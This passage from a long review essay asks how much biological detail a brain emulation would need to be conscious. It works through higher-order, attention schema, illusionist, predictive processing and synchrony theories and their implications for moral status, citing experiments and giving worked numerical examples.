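An emulation could copy the frontal lobes in detail but reduce each visual area to a few averages. It might then represent itself as seeing a vivid sunset, although nothing in its visual areas represents one. On Rosenthal's view, it would experience a vivid sunset, because experience depends on the higher-order state even when that state is mistaken. Philosophers call a higher-order state "empty" when the first-order state it describes doesn't exist.

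The philosopher Ned Block argued in 2011 that the theory is incoherent because it allows empty higher-order thoughts, which are about first-order states that don't exist. The theory implies that there is something it is like to have an empty thought. But if a conscious state is one that a higher-order thought is about, no state is conscious in this case, because the first-order state doesn't exist and no further thought is about the empty thought. Rosenthal replied that consciousness is a matter of how one's mental life appears to oneself, so someone who seems to themselves to be in pain experiences pain, whether or not a first-order pain state exists. This reply removes the contradiction but makes the first-order state irrelevant to what the experience is like. A simple program with a sufficiently detailed false description of its own agony might then be suffering, if the description counted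 as the right kind of thought.

Lau and Fleming can avoid this result because they take the content of experience from the first-order state, so a person whose visual areas don't represent a sunset can't experience one. Their monitors can still mistake noise for a real signal. Cleeremans also requires something for the monitor to describe, and writes that "You cannot know what is not (sufficiently) there."

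Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues go further in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, arguing that experience requires both content in a suitable format and access to that content by other systems. Higher-order states might provide the access, but access without the content would be unconscious processing. This argument rules out empty experiences, but it rests mainly on a proposal about what should count as consciousness rather than on new evidence.

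In his part of the 2025 paper with Fleming, Dehaene describes a monkey experiment that comes close to a real case of an empty state. Prefrontal neurons became strongly active whenever a monkey reported seeing a faint dot, even on trials with no dot. But these were probably not empty states, because random activity in the visual cortex could have caused the false reports.

Whether a degraded emulation would overrate its own vision depends on how its monitor works. In the example with the light, doubling the noise made the monitor bet high more often. In Pasquali and colleagues' networks, noise instead reduced high bets from 55% to 31%. An emulation with crude sensory areas could therefore report vivid experiences or complain that it sees badly, and its reports would be poor evidence about which higher-order theory is true.

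### The prefrontal cortex

Higher-order theorists have usually placed the monitor in the prefrontal cortex. If they are right, an emulation of the visual cortex alone would not be conscious, however detailed it was. Fleming reports that activity in the middle of the prefrontal cortex tracks people's confidence early in a decision, and that an area near the front of the brain becomes involved later. Researchers have also changed people's confidence without changing their accuracy, by applying magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex or by training people to alter their own brain activity. These findings are good evidence that the prefrontal cortex contributes to confidence, but weaker evidence about experience, because Fleming distinguishes explicit judgements of confidence from the automatic monitoring that some higher-order theorists consider necessary for consciousness.

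Experiments in which people don't have to report what they see address part of this problem. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues conclude that prefrontal activity usually falls substantially in these experiments, but in most of them some prefrontal areas, such as the inferior frontal cortex, remain linked to conscious vision. The monitor might therefore be much smaller than the whole prefrontal cortex, or it might be elsewhere, since Timmermans and colleagues allow metarepresentations to occur anywhere in the brain. A modeller who doesn't know where the monitor is has a reason to treat every cortical area with similar care.

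How closely an emulation must copy the prefrontal cortex depends on which version of the theory is right. Dehaene describes recordings from monkeys in which prefrontal neurons encoded which picture an animal had seen, its position in a sequence and whether the sequence broke a rule. The same population of neurons encoded each of these in a different pattern of activity, and averaging over the whole area would lose those patterns. If Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts are encoded this way, the emulation's monitor must simulate individual neurons or many small groups of them.

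Fleming's monitor could be much coarser. In a brain-scanning study by his group, people learned to expect whether they would see anything and which image it would be, such as a face or a house. They didn't have to report what they saw. Activity in visual areas reflected surprise about which image appeared, while activity in the medial prefrontal cortex reflected surprise about whether anything was visible. Each point in such a scan averages over a very large number of neurons, so at least part of the prefrontal signal survives that averaging.

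## Do attention schema theory and illusionism make detail irrelevant?

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory explains why people believe they have experiences. Illusionists hold that theories of consciousness should explain this belief, because experience as people usually conceive of it does not exist. If either view is right, an emulation needs the mechanism that produces the belief, and small networks can contain part of that mechanism. Detail still matters because a model can be too coarse to form the belief the way people do.

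### A model of attention

Graziano starts with how the brain controls movement. The brain keeps a simplified model of the body, called the body schema, which is why people know where their arms are even with their eyes closed. The model leaves out bones and tendons, and it can be wrong. Some amputees still feel a missing arm because their body schema still includes it.

The brain also has to control its attention. At any moment a few signals win a competition in the cortex, and the brain processes those in depth. Graziano proposed in 2011 that the brain keeps a model of this process, the attention schema, which describes where attention is and predicts what it will do next. In *The attention schema theory*, Webb and Graziano argue that the brain almost certainly has such a model, because attention is complex and controlling something efficiently requires a model of it.

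The schema leaves out neurons and synapses, so it represents attention as something without physical parts, an inner power that takes hold of things and makes them vivid. When someone looks at an apple, the visual system models the apple and the attention schema models the attention on it. The person draws on both models and reports a subjective experience of an apple. Graziano holds that this report puts the schema's description of attention into words. *Illusionism Big and Small* classes the theory as a kind of higher-order theory, although the higher-order state is an automatic model rather than a deliberate thought.

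A stimulus that people are unaware of can still attract their attention, but they can't sustain that attention, suppress it or shift it to one side. Graziano's theory predicts this if awareness indicates a working schema, but a workspace theorist could also explain it by saying that control of attention depends on broadcast.

### Networks with an attention schema

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested whether a model of attention helps an agent control its attention. The agent is a network with three layers of 200 units. It has ten steps to get a paddle underneath a ball that falls through a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. Random noise fills the grid except inside a window of 3 by 3 pixels, which is the agent's spotlight of attention. The agent can move the spotlight, and a second grid, the schema, shows the spotlight's position.

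After 150,000 training games, the agent scored about 3.5 out of 5 for keeping the spotlight on the ball and about 0.8 out of 2 for catching it. Agents that never had the schema scored only about 0.4 for tracking. The clear patch in the noisy grid already revealed where the spotlight was, so they could have learned to track the ball without a schema. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one with more training, might do so.

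Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether an agent could learn a schema by itself. Their second grid contained a black square that the agent could move independently of its spotlight. This agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking and 1.73 out of 2 for catching, while an agent that learned without the square scored −0.39 and −0.84. An agent with an exact schema did no better than the agent with the square. The square's position gave only hints about where the spotlight was. A separate network could locate the spotlight 60% of the time from the noisy image alone and 81% of the time with the square as well. The square helped most at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was obvious and the agent hardly needed a schema.

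But the agent was given part of the schema, because the square was the same size as the spotlight, started each game in the same place and moved down one row at every step. Piefke and colleagues also removed the memory of earlier frames that Wilterson and Graziano had given their agent, so the square may have helped partly by storing information. Still, the result suggests that a rough schema can serve the same function as an exact one, so an emulation might tolerate some errors in its copy of the schema.

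A model of attention may also help agents deal with one another. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, reported preliminary results in which such a model improved coordination. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, had one network judge whether a pattern of attention came from another network or was a scrambled version, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

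| | Judge has a schema | Judge has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Judged network has a schema | 80.9% correct | 70.6% correct |
| Judged network has no schema | 54.6% correct | 52.8% correct |

The schema had a larger effect on the network being observed. Learning to predict its own attention made that attention easier for other networks to identify. In a second task, pairs of networks coloured in a picture and lost points if they chose the same pixels. Pairs averaged a reward of 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when only one did and 1.76 when neither did. The schema did not improve ordinary image recognition, so these gains probably weren't just due to a bigger network.

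Engineering results are more mixed. In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) added a module that compresses a network's attention patterns into a small set of codes. Accuracy on a pair of tasks about triangles rose from 78.7% to 96.7%, but most gains on language tests were below one percentage point. The version without the module did better on some images altered to fool the network.

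Together, these studies are decent evidence that a model of attention is useful. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* draws the same limited conclusion from the 2021 experiment. None of the studies tested whether a schema leads a system to believe that it has experiences. Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to the question of whether their own agent is conscious. In their view, the agent has a simple version of the information that leads people to believe they have experiences, but it can't put that information into words. The small-network objection is less troubling for Graziano than for other theorists because he thinks consciousness comes in degrees.

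Farrell and colleagues also argue that the principle doesn't depend on how a system implements attention, whether through competition between neurons or the quite different mechanism in language models. If they are right, spikes and receptors are at most supporting detail.

### What Graziano says about uploading

Graziano told Princeton Alumni Weekly in 2019 that he expected computers to be conscious in the way people are within a couple of decades, but that copying a particular person's mind might take a couple of centuries. Most of what he says about detail concerns copying a particular person's mind.

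In a 2013 essay quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Virtual afterlives will transform humanity* (2013), Graziano wrote that a simulation of someone's brain "won't need to replicate every last detail". He later described more demanding requirements. An article quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *The challenges of copying a mind* (2016) lists what a scan would have to capture, including the type of each neuron and synapse, the synapse's size or activity, its neurotransmitter, and how quickly the cell makes and reabsorbs that neurotransmitter. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's interview *Michael Graziano on The Evolution of Consciousness and Mind Uploading*, he estimates that a first crude copy would need a scan resolution of about 100 nanometres, enough to show synapses and the thinnest branches of neurons. He says that capturing every nuance might require molecular detail, and that nobody will know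 until people try.

The 2016 article also claims that a simulated brain would be conscious according to every theory grounded in neuroscience. That is too strong, since integrated information theory implies that a brain simulated on an ordinary computer would not be conscious.

Graziano's two questions are harder to separate for an emulation than for a machine built from scratch. An engineer can give an agent a schema of 100 pixels, but someone emulating a brain has to copy an existing schema without knowing exactly which neurons encode it, and so may need far more detail than the theory requires. A regional model could perhaps represent that attention is on sight rather than hearing, but not that it is on one face rather than another, so its schema would have very little to describe.

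### Illusionism

Graziano agrees with much of illusionism but prefers the word "caricature", because a caricature is a distorted picture of something real, in this case attention. Illusionism is more general and does not depend on attention. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to the icons on a computer screen, which help the user but look nothing like what happens inside the machine. According to Keith Frankish, who gave the view its name, introspection misrepresents ordinary brain processes as having a private, indescribable feel. Chandaria and colleagues stress that Frankish accepts that people see things, think and have pains. He denies that these states have an extra phenomenal layer that no physical or functional account could explain. Illusionists then have to explain why people are so sure that this layer exists.

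David Chalmers and other critics object that an illusion of pain is itself an experience, and that seeming to be in agony is surely awful, whatever causes it. Illusionists reply that "seeming" here means only that the brain represents itself as being in a certain state, which leads to certain judgements and reactions. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that is all there is to seeming to be in pain, and neither has persuaded the other.

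If people are wrong about having a phenomenal layer, an emulation that used the same kind of mechanism as people do to judge that it has experiences would be wrong in the same way, and it would lack nothing that people have. Illusionists therefore have no reason to worry that a program could copy all of a brain's functions and leave the experience out.

Detail still matters on these views. Chandaria and colleagues point out that illusionists distinguish unconscious processing from processing that comes with an impression of experience, so a model could have only the unconscious kind. For example, three programs might all print the sentence "I am having a vivid experience of red." The first prints it whenever someone presses a key. The second has learned from human writing that such sentences often follow questions about colour. Only the third, an emulation, has the mechanism that illusionists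 are trying to explain. Its simulated visual areas represent red, its self-model describes that activity as a vivid experience, and its speech areas report the description.

A researcher can't tell the programs apart by what they say, but could do so by intervening on their internal workings. On Graziano's version, if the researcher shifted the emulation's attention away from a red object while leaving its visual representation intact, its claims to be aware of the object should fade. If the researcher altered the attention schema instead, the emulation should claim awareness of something it wasn't attending to, much as an amputee feels a missing arm. A program that had only learned which sentences people write would have no attention schema to alter.

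On Dennett's view, there is no sharp answer to how good the copy of the mechanism must be. He denied that there is a single place or moment in the brain at which information becomes conscious, and he compared being conscious to being famous. There is no exact number of people who must know a singer's name before the singer is famous. Likewise, a gradually simplified emulation might pass through stages at which it was neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, even to someone who knew everything about it.

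François Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience* (2022), makes a related argument about views on which consciousness is a real physical process that introspection partly misdescribes. On these views, "consciousness" refers to whichever process best matches people's introspective judgements. Other species have processes that resemble it in some ways but not others, so in some cases only a decision about how to use the word could settle whether they are conscious. Kammerer cites Jonathan Birch's argument that the word could refer to at least two processes, one neural and one functional. A detailed emulation would have only the functional process, and adding more detail to the software wouldn't give it the neural one.

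### Why pain would still matter

Most people think pain is bad because of how it feels. Kammerer gives the example of surgery under anaesthesia, when a patient's brain may still enter states close to pain. People worry little about these states because they assume nobody feels them. But if no state has a phenomenal feel, as illusionism claims, surgery without an anaesthetic might seem no worse than surgery with one. Critics therefore object that illusionism cannot explain why pain matters.

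Frankish accepts that pains exist, so he can reply that they are bad because of what they do to people. Severe pain seizes attention, drives out other thoughts, causes dread and makes people desperate for it to stop. A general anaesthetic prevents nearly all of this, so the illusionist can still say that anaesthesia matters enormously. The reply is less convincing about why these effects are bad in themselves. An alarm that interrupts everything a robot is doing has some of the same effects, and few people would pity the robot. The illusionist has to say that the robot's alarm is too simple to matter morally, and then explain what added complexity would make it matter.

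Kammerer doubts that the functional states behind the illusion can have the special moral importance that people give to experience. One reason is the indeterminacy he describes, since it seems arbitrary to let a decision about a word settle whether a creature matters morally. He also argues that people are confident pain is bad because its badness seems obvious when they attend to it. If introspection is wrong about what pain is, it is also unreliable about pain's value.

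Kammerer suggests that ethics could rely more on desires, which vary along several dimensions. He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, and he warns against looking for another single property to divide creatures into those that count and those that don't. But relying on desires raises similar problems. It may be unclear whether a simple system wants anything, and people may think their desires important partly because of how hunger or longing seems to feel. Kammerer can tolerate the first problem better than his opponents can, because he isn't using desire as a threshold, but the second is harder for him. Leonard Dung has defended the importance of sentience against both of Kammerer's arguments, and Kammerer replies in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

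*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an artificial person need not be conscious or sentient. It bases moral status on certain moral powers, which an agent must have in a robust and stable form.

These answers imply different levels of detail:

| Basis of moral status | What the emulation must reproduce | Coarsest model that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The illusion of experience | Specific mental states, a self-model that misdescribes them, and judgements based on it | Point neurons, or small groups with specific responses |
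| What pain does | Interruption, avoidance, dread and an urge to make it stop | A regional model for a crude aversion, point neurons for dread of something in particular |
| Desires, in degrees | Wants that guide choice and learning | No fixed minimum, but coarser models can want fewer things |
| Moral powers | Stable capacities for moral agency | A working emulation of most of a human brain, probably with learning |

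An emulation could therefore matter morally without being able to form any belief about its own experience. Asis's fly model, an early test of how far this idea extends, learned a simple aversion to an odour paired with simulated punishment. But the punishment was only a signal that changed some synapses, and nothing in the published results suggests that the model wanted it to stop. If pain matters morally because of what it does, the model has at most one small part of what matters.

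## Could a model of brain regions be conscious if predictive processing is right?

Predictive processing is the view that the brain perceives the world by predicting its own sensory input and revising its predictions when they are wrong. The theory's equations describe estimates and errors rather than cells, so a coarse model could in principle implement them. Models of brain regions also reproduce some of the differences in brain activity between awake and unconscious people. But most of these models make no predictions about a world, and they have far too few variables to predict what a person sees.

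### Predictions, errors and precision

On this view, the brain is a hierarchy in which each level estimates what is causing the activity in the level below and sends down a prediction of that activity. The lower level sends back only the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and what it actually received. In vision, a low level might estimate where the edges are, and a higher one might estimate which object they belong to. The estimate at a middle level is a compromise, because it should fit both the signals from below and the prediction from above.

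The brain weights each error by its precision, the inverse of its variance, so reliable signals change the estimate more than noisy ones. If a level holds a single estimate, μ, the simplest update rule is

new μ = μ + k[πₓ(x − μ) − πₚ(μ − p)]

Here x is the signal from below, p is the prediction from above, πₓ and πₚ are their precisions, and k sets the size of each step.

Suppose someone expects a cup to be 10 cm from the edge of a desk, but their eyes signal 20 cm. The visual signal has a variance of 1 and the expectation has a variance of 4, so their precisions are 1 and 0.25. With k = 0.4, the estimate starts at 10 and changes as follows.

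| Step | μ | x − μ | μ − p | Change | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 × (10 − 0) = 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 × (6 − 1) = 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 0.4 × (4 − 1.5) = 1 | 17 |

Each change is half the previous one, so the estimate settles at 18. In dim light the variance of the visual signal might rise to 4. The two precisions would then be equal, so the estimate would settle at 15, halfway between what the person expects and what they see.

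Many predictive processing theorists identify attention with the control of precision. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* (Rorot, 2021) gives the example of two photographs of an aeroplane. The second photograph has splashes of mud added and an engine missing. The brain gives the splashes high precision because they are such a strong signal. Viewers notice the missing engine only after the brain has accounted for the mud.

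Free energy combines these errors into one number, which the brain tries to keep low. In the example, it is half the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by its precision, plus a constant. Without the constant, free energy falls from 50 to 20, 12.5 and 10.6 over the three steps, and its minimum is 10. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) defines free energy more generally as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the brain's beliefs have moved from its earlier ones, and accuracy is how well they predict the input. The penalty for complexity stops the brain from revising its beliefs to fit every bit of noise.

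People can also reduce their errors by acting, for example by moving the cup to where they expected it. Theorists call this active inference.

### From perception to consciousness

None of this implies consciousness. A pocket calculator can do the arithmetic in the table, and much of the brain's own prediction is presumably unconscious. Whyte and colleagues, who include Karl Friston, Anil Seth and Jakob Hohwy, say that active inference is not a theory of consciousness, although they think one is implicit in the models that use it. Chandaria and colleagues similarly distinguish a theory *for* consciousness science from a theory *of* consciousness. Predictive processing is good at explaining why people see one thing rather than another, but it needs an addition to explain why only some of the brain's predictions are conscious.

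Hohwy suggests that people consciously perceive whatever the brain currently considers the most probable explanation of its input, provided the explanation is also precise. This explains binocular rivalry well. When one eye is shown a face and the other a house, the brain assumes the two can't be in the same place and accepts one of them. The other eye's input remains unexplained, and the resulting errors eventually make the brain switch. Rorot notes that this account concerns conscious access and doesn't try to explain phenomenal experience. Seth also uses predictive processing to explain what people perceive, but gives a special role to predictions about the state of the body.

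Friston suggests that conscious systems are those that plan by modeling their own future. To plan, an agent has to estimate the free energy it would expect after each possible course of action. Someone in a dark room, for example, might compare reaching for the cup now with turning on the light first, which takes longer but makes the next sensory signal more reliable. *Conscious active inference I* adopts Friston's idea and adds that the agent must simulate possible futures fast enough to choose a plan within a few hundred milliseconds. But a chess program also compares possible futures, so planning alone seems too weak a requirement. *Consciousness in active inference* has a stricter one, attributing consciousness to a system that continually evaluates, over both short and long timescales, whether things are turning out as a creature of its kind would expect.

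According to the "beautiful loop" theory, which Ruben Laukkonen, Friston and Shamil Chandaria published in 2025, the brain's model of the world has to be available to the brain itself. The brain settles on a unified model of its situation, including a model of itself. That model then becomes part of the input to the process that produced it, much as people hear their own voices when they speak. Laukkonen and his colleagues also propose a "hyper-model" that controls precision across the whole system. They call the result epistemic depth, which *Awareness of being* describes as the degree to which a system models its own capacity for knowing. As with recurrent processing theory, specifying what information the loop must carry is harder than building a loop.

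*Active Inference as a Computational Framework for Consciousness* argues that such proposals need refinement before they amount to a theory of the process behind consciousness. Rorot compares nine accounts and concludes that they share two elements, the precision and the complexity of the brain's internal model. If these are the minimum, an emulation needs a model of something and a way to represent how reliable that model is.

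### How researchers fit regional models to brain scans

The models that researchers have fitted to conscious and unconscious brains were built for a different purpose. Herzog, Mediano and colleagues (2024), in *Neural mass modeling for the masses*, describe one of the most widely used kinds, the dynamic mean field model. Building one takes five steps:

1. Divide the brain into regions, usually fewer than 100.
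2. Give each region one excitatory and one inhibitory group of neurons, each with an average firing rate.
3. Connect the excitatory groups according to MRI scans of the brain's long-distance fibres, and multiply every connection by the same factor, G.
4. Adjust the inhibition in each region until its excitatory group fires about three or four times per second.
5. Convert the firing rates into a simulated fMRI signal (a slow measure of blood oxygen), and change G until the signal resembles real scans.

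The fourth step once took more than two months on a 32-core cluster. Herzog and colleagues replaced it with a formula that calculates each region's inhibition from the strength of its connections, which let them fit a model with 1,000 regions.

To judge the resemblance, researchers calculate which regions' activity rises and falls together during a short period of the scan. They repeat this for later periods and measure how similar the patterns are to one another. A good model has the same mix of similar and dissimilar patterns as the brain, so the coordination between its regions changes about as much as it does in the brain.

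Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Whole-brain modelling identifies distinct but convergent paths to unconsciousness in anaesthesia*, used a model with 68 cortical regions to study two ways of losing consciousness. The first was anaesthesia with propofol, a drug that strengthens the effect of inhibitory GABA-A receptors. They scanned 16 people awake and anaesthetised, and used a separate map of the density of these receptors in each region. One setting in the model controlled how much the receptors strengthened inhibition. The model matched the awake scans best with this setting at 0.02, and the anaesthetised scans best at 0.52.

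Some improvement was inevitable, because Luppi and colleagues chose the second value for its fit to the anaesthetised scans. Their control is more informative, because the match became significantly worse when they shuffled the receptor densities between regions or gave every region the average density. They kept the setting at the value chosen for the real map, which may have put the altered maps at a disadvantage, but the result still suggests that the location of the increased inhibition matters as well as the amount.

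The second way was to simulate brain injury. Luppi and colleagues fitted the model to 20 healthy people, then replaced its wiring with the average wiring of 21 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness. Without further fitting, the model's activity became more like the patients' than the healthy people's. Random wiring also produced activity typical of unconsciousness. At this coarse level, a waking brain's activity seems to depend on fairly specific wiring and to be harder to produce than an unconscious brain's.

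### The perturbational complexity index

To compute another signature of consciousness, the perturbational complexity index, researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex and record electrical activity at the scalp. They estimate which parts of the cortex respond at each moment, write the result as a grid of ones and zeros, and compress the grid. The index is the compressed size, scaled so that different recordings are comparable.

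A small grid might cover four regions at four moments. If every region responds at the first two moments and then stops, each row is 1100, and "1100 four times" describes the whole grid. If the rows are 1010, 0110, 0001 and 1101, no similarly short description works. In dreamless sleep and under many anaesthetics, the response tends to stay near the pulse or spread as a uniform wave, so the grid compresses well. In people who are awake, different regions respond at different times, so the index is higher.

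Cofré, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-Brain Models to Explore Altered States of Consciousness from the Bottom Up*, propose testing whole-brain models with the index. A modeller can imitate the pulse with a brief extra input to one region and calculate the index from the simulated response. Cofré and colleagues also recommend a simpler measure, based on how hard spontaneous brain activity is to compress, which needs no pulse. It has distinguished states of consciousness in studies of anaesthesia, coma, sleep and psychedelic drugs. A high score on this measure can't be sufficient for consciousness, because random noise is the hardest signal to compress and would score highest. The index avoids this problem by counting only activity that the pulse reliably causes. But a model might still score well on the index just because its regions are connected in varied ways, even if none of them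 represents anything.

### Do regional models predict anything?

A model can match a signature of consciousness without performing inference. Swapping the labels of a visual region and a motor region throughout Luppi and colleagues' simulated data wouldn't change the model's score, because the score depends on how patterns of coordination change, not on what any region does. The model's regions receive input from one another, but it has no simulated eyes or ears to supply anything to predict.

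The update rule for the cup has the same form as a simple population-rate equation. In both, a value moves towards a weighted combination of its inputs, so one group of neurons could carry out the calculation. But the calculation is about a cup only because x depends on where the cup is and μ guides what the person does. A region isn't estimating anything about the world just because its firing rate settles between the rates of its neighbours, so the shared form doesn't show that every regional model performs inference.

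A modeller could add simulated senses, but the model would still have too few variables. Suppose a low level of vision divides the scene into 32 by 32 patches, about the resolution of a small icon, and estimates ten features in each, such as colour and the orientation of edges. That makes 10,240 estimates, each with its own error, so the level needs 20,480 variables. Luppi and colleagues' model has two firing rates in each of 68 regions, or 136 for the whole cortex, which is about 150 times too few for this one crude level. A model with 1,000 regions has 2,000 firing rates, which is still about ten times too few even if every region were devoted to vision.

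Giving every scene in a person's life its own code wouldn't support this kind of correction, even if 136 firing rates can form enough combinations to do so. If the cup moves and the desk doesn't, the brain has to revise its estimate of the cup and leave its estimate of the desk alone, so it needs a separate error for each. The model would have to expand a heavily compressed code into separate features before comparing it with the input, and it would need the missing variables to do that.

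The proposals differ in what else they would require.

| Proposal | What the model must contain | What a typical regional model has |
|---|---|---|
| Hohwy | Competing explanations of a scene, with precisions | Too few variables to describe a scene |
| Friston | Predictions of what its own possible actions would lead to | No actions and no model of their effects |
| Beautiful loop | A unified model of the world that feeds back into the process that produced it | Feedback, but no model of the world to feed back |

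None of these requires spikes. A rate model with tens of thousands of small groups of neurons, each responding to a particular feature, could hold the estimates and errors for one crude level of vision. Precision might not need much biological detail either. Rorot reports that theorists link different kinds of precision to different neurotransmitters, but a model might replace the molecules with a few adjustable strengths, much as Luppi and colleagues' model represents propofol with one setting. Copying a particular person's expectations or memories, however, would probably still require scanning individual synapses.

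A regional model might still qualify for a much poorer kind of experience. If it tracked a few quantities, such as how bright its surroundings were and whether it was safe, and used them to choose between actions, it would make real predictions with very few variables, and the equations set no minimum number. But then a slightly elaborate thermostat might qualify too, so the small-network objection would apply to predictive processing as it does to the other theories. The proposals to require a self-model or a loop are partly attempts to avoid this objection, but none of them specifies how rich the self-model must be.

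### Wiese's argument about conventional computers

Even a model that made all the right predictions might only simulate a conscious system. Wiese and Friston (2021) allowed that a system could perform the computations associated with consciousness without being conscious, and in 2024 the philosopher Wanja Wiese proposed a way to identify such systems. He begins with the free energy principle, according to which a system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising free energy. Its internal states affect the outside world only through its actions, and the world affects them only through its senses.

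Wiese assumes that certain computations are enough for consciousness in living organisms, then asks what organisms have that an ordinary computer running the same computations would lack. He considers four differences:

- An organism's particular body strongly constrains which computations it performs.
- The computations use little energy.
- The physical states that carry out the computation affect one another in the same pattern as the states it describes.
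- The organism stays alive partly because it performs the computations.

He doubts that a machine would need the first two, because animals with very different bodies may be conscious and it is hard to see why saving energy should matter to experience. The fourth would exclude most machines, but he thinks requiring it depends on strong assumptions about consciousness. He takes the third most seriously.

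In a brain, a sensory neuron acts directly on the neurons it connects to. When a conventional computer simulates two connected neurons, both are numbers in memory, and a separate processor reads one number and changes the other. Wiese illustrates why this might matter with a brain made of silicon neurons. Engineers could in principle take such a brain out of a vat and connect it to a robot's body without changing its internal structure. With a brain simulated on a conventional computer, they could only copy the program to the robot, because no part of the machine is the simulated brain. Wiese accepts that some people will think copying the program is good enough, and says he has no decisive argument against them.

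One could reply using David Chalmers's account of computation. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2011), he argues that mental properties depend on a system's causal topology, the pattern in which its parts affect one another. Replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one preserves this pattern, as long as the same parts depend on one another in the same way. A processor that carries influence from one stored number to another could be another kind of link. Most neurons also act on one another through an intermediary, the chemicals they release.

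Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue more generally that anyone who claims a simulation can't be conscious must identify a structure that matters for consciousness and that the simulation lacks. They also argue that the relevant parts of a computer don't have to be its hardware components. A simulated neuron could be a real part of the system if changing its value changed the rest of the system as it would in a brain. They leave open whether ordinary computers meet their full conditions.

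Wiese does identify a structure that the simulation lacks. The processor differs in an important way from the chemicals between neurons, because every simulated connection uses the same few circuits, while each synapse in a brain is a separate physical thing. But Wiese's main reason for thinking that this difference affects consciousness is that the conscious beings we know of can be detached from their surroundings, and they may have this trait because they are animals, not because consciousness requires it.

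If Wiese is right, adding detail to a program on a conventional computer won't make it conscious, because the extra variables will also interact only through the processor. But he allows that computers without separate memory and processing units might meet his condition, and brain-inspired chips, such as those that ran the fly's connectome, come closer to that design. So a fairly coarse predictive model on such chips might be a better candidate than a molecular simulation on a conventional supercomputer.

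## Do synchrony and dynamic core theories require accurate spike timing?

Neural synchrony theories concern when neurons fire relative to one another, so an emulation would have to synchronize many neurons to within a few milliseconds. The dynamic core hypothesis concerns groups of neurons that interact over hundreds of milliseconds, so it allows much larger timing errors. Neither theory can reasonably require an emulation to reproduce a brain's exact sequence of spikes, because a living brain would not repeat that sequence either.

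### Binding by synchrony

When someone looks at a red square next to a blue circle, different neurons respond to red, blue, square and circle. The brain has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. In the late 1980s, Wolf Singer's group in Frankfurt found that neurons in a cat's visual cortex tended to fire in step, about 40 times per second, when they were responding to parts of the same object. Singer proposed that the brain uses this timing to mark which features belong together, so the neurons for "red" and "square" fire together, and those for "blue" and "circle" fire together at a different point in the 25-millisecond cycle. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that synchronous firing at around this frequency also makes us conscious of the features it links.

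*Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks* (Moyal and Edelman, 2019) traces the idea that synchrony marks features as belonging together, and notes that Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon challenged it. One of their objections was that the brain would have to work out which features belong together before synchrony could mark them, and the theory doesn't explain how it does this.

### How much error a rhythm survives

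To measure how well neurons follow a rhythm, draw each spike as an arrow on a clock face whose hand goes round once per cycle, then average the arrows. The average has a length of 1 if every spike comes at the same point in the cycle, and 0 if the spikes are spread evenly around it. This length is called phase locking. Suppose an emulation shifts each spike by a random amount, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of s seconds. At a frequency of f cycles per second, the shifts multiply phase locking by

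exp(−(2πfs)²/2)

At 40 Hz with errors of 5 milliseconds, 2πfs is 1.26 and half its square is 0.79, so 45% of the locking remains.

| Frequency | 1 ms error | 5 ms error | 10 ms error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | Almost 100% | 95% | 82% |
| 20 Hz | 99% | 82% | 45% |
| 40 Hz | 97% | 45% | 4% |

These figures describe how well one neuron follows a shared rhythm. If two neurons have independent timing errors, the locking between them falls by the square of the same factor, so errors of 5 milliseconds leave 21% of it at 40 Hz.

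Timing errors that all the neurons share do no harm, since neurons that all fire 10 milliseconds late are still synchronised. But a constant error in one pathway could be worse than random errors. If the neurons for a red square and a blue circle fire in opposite halves of a 25-millisecond cycle, delaying all the colour neurons by 12.5 milliseconds makes "red" fire with "circle" and "blue" with "square". Every neuron is still synchronised with some others, but on Singer's account the emulation would see a blue square and a red circle.

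The formula applies to the errors that remain once the network is running. These may be smaller than the errors in its parts, because neurons firing in a rhythm correct one another's timing. Connection delays can also set the rhythm's frequency, as they did in Dehaene and Changeux's workspace model. Point neurons with accurate delays might therefore be enough for synchrony.

### Gamma activity without awareness

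*Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021) reports that gamma synchrony (synchrony in rhythms above about 30 Hz) can persist or even increase during epileptic seizures in which people lose consciousness. This suggests that gamma synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness.

Words that people don't see can also produce gamma activity. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from 176 sites inside the brains of ten patients with epilepsy. They flashed words for 29 milliseconds, with or without a mask after them. The patients could not see the masked words and did no better than chance at judging their emotional tone. Even so, 24% of the sites responded to masked words, for an average of 60 milliseconds, and gamma activity increased. Visible words affected 69% of the sites, for an average of 378 milliseconds,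 and produced a larger increase in gamma. Only the visible words increased synchrony between distant sites, mainly in the beta range (13 to 30 Hz).

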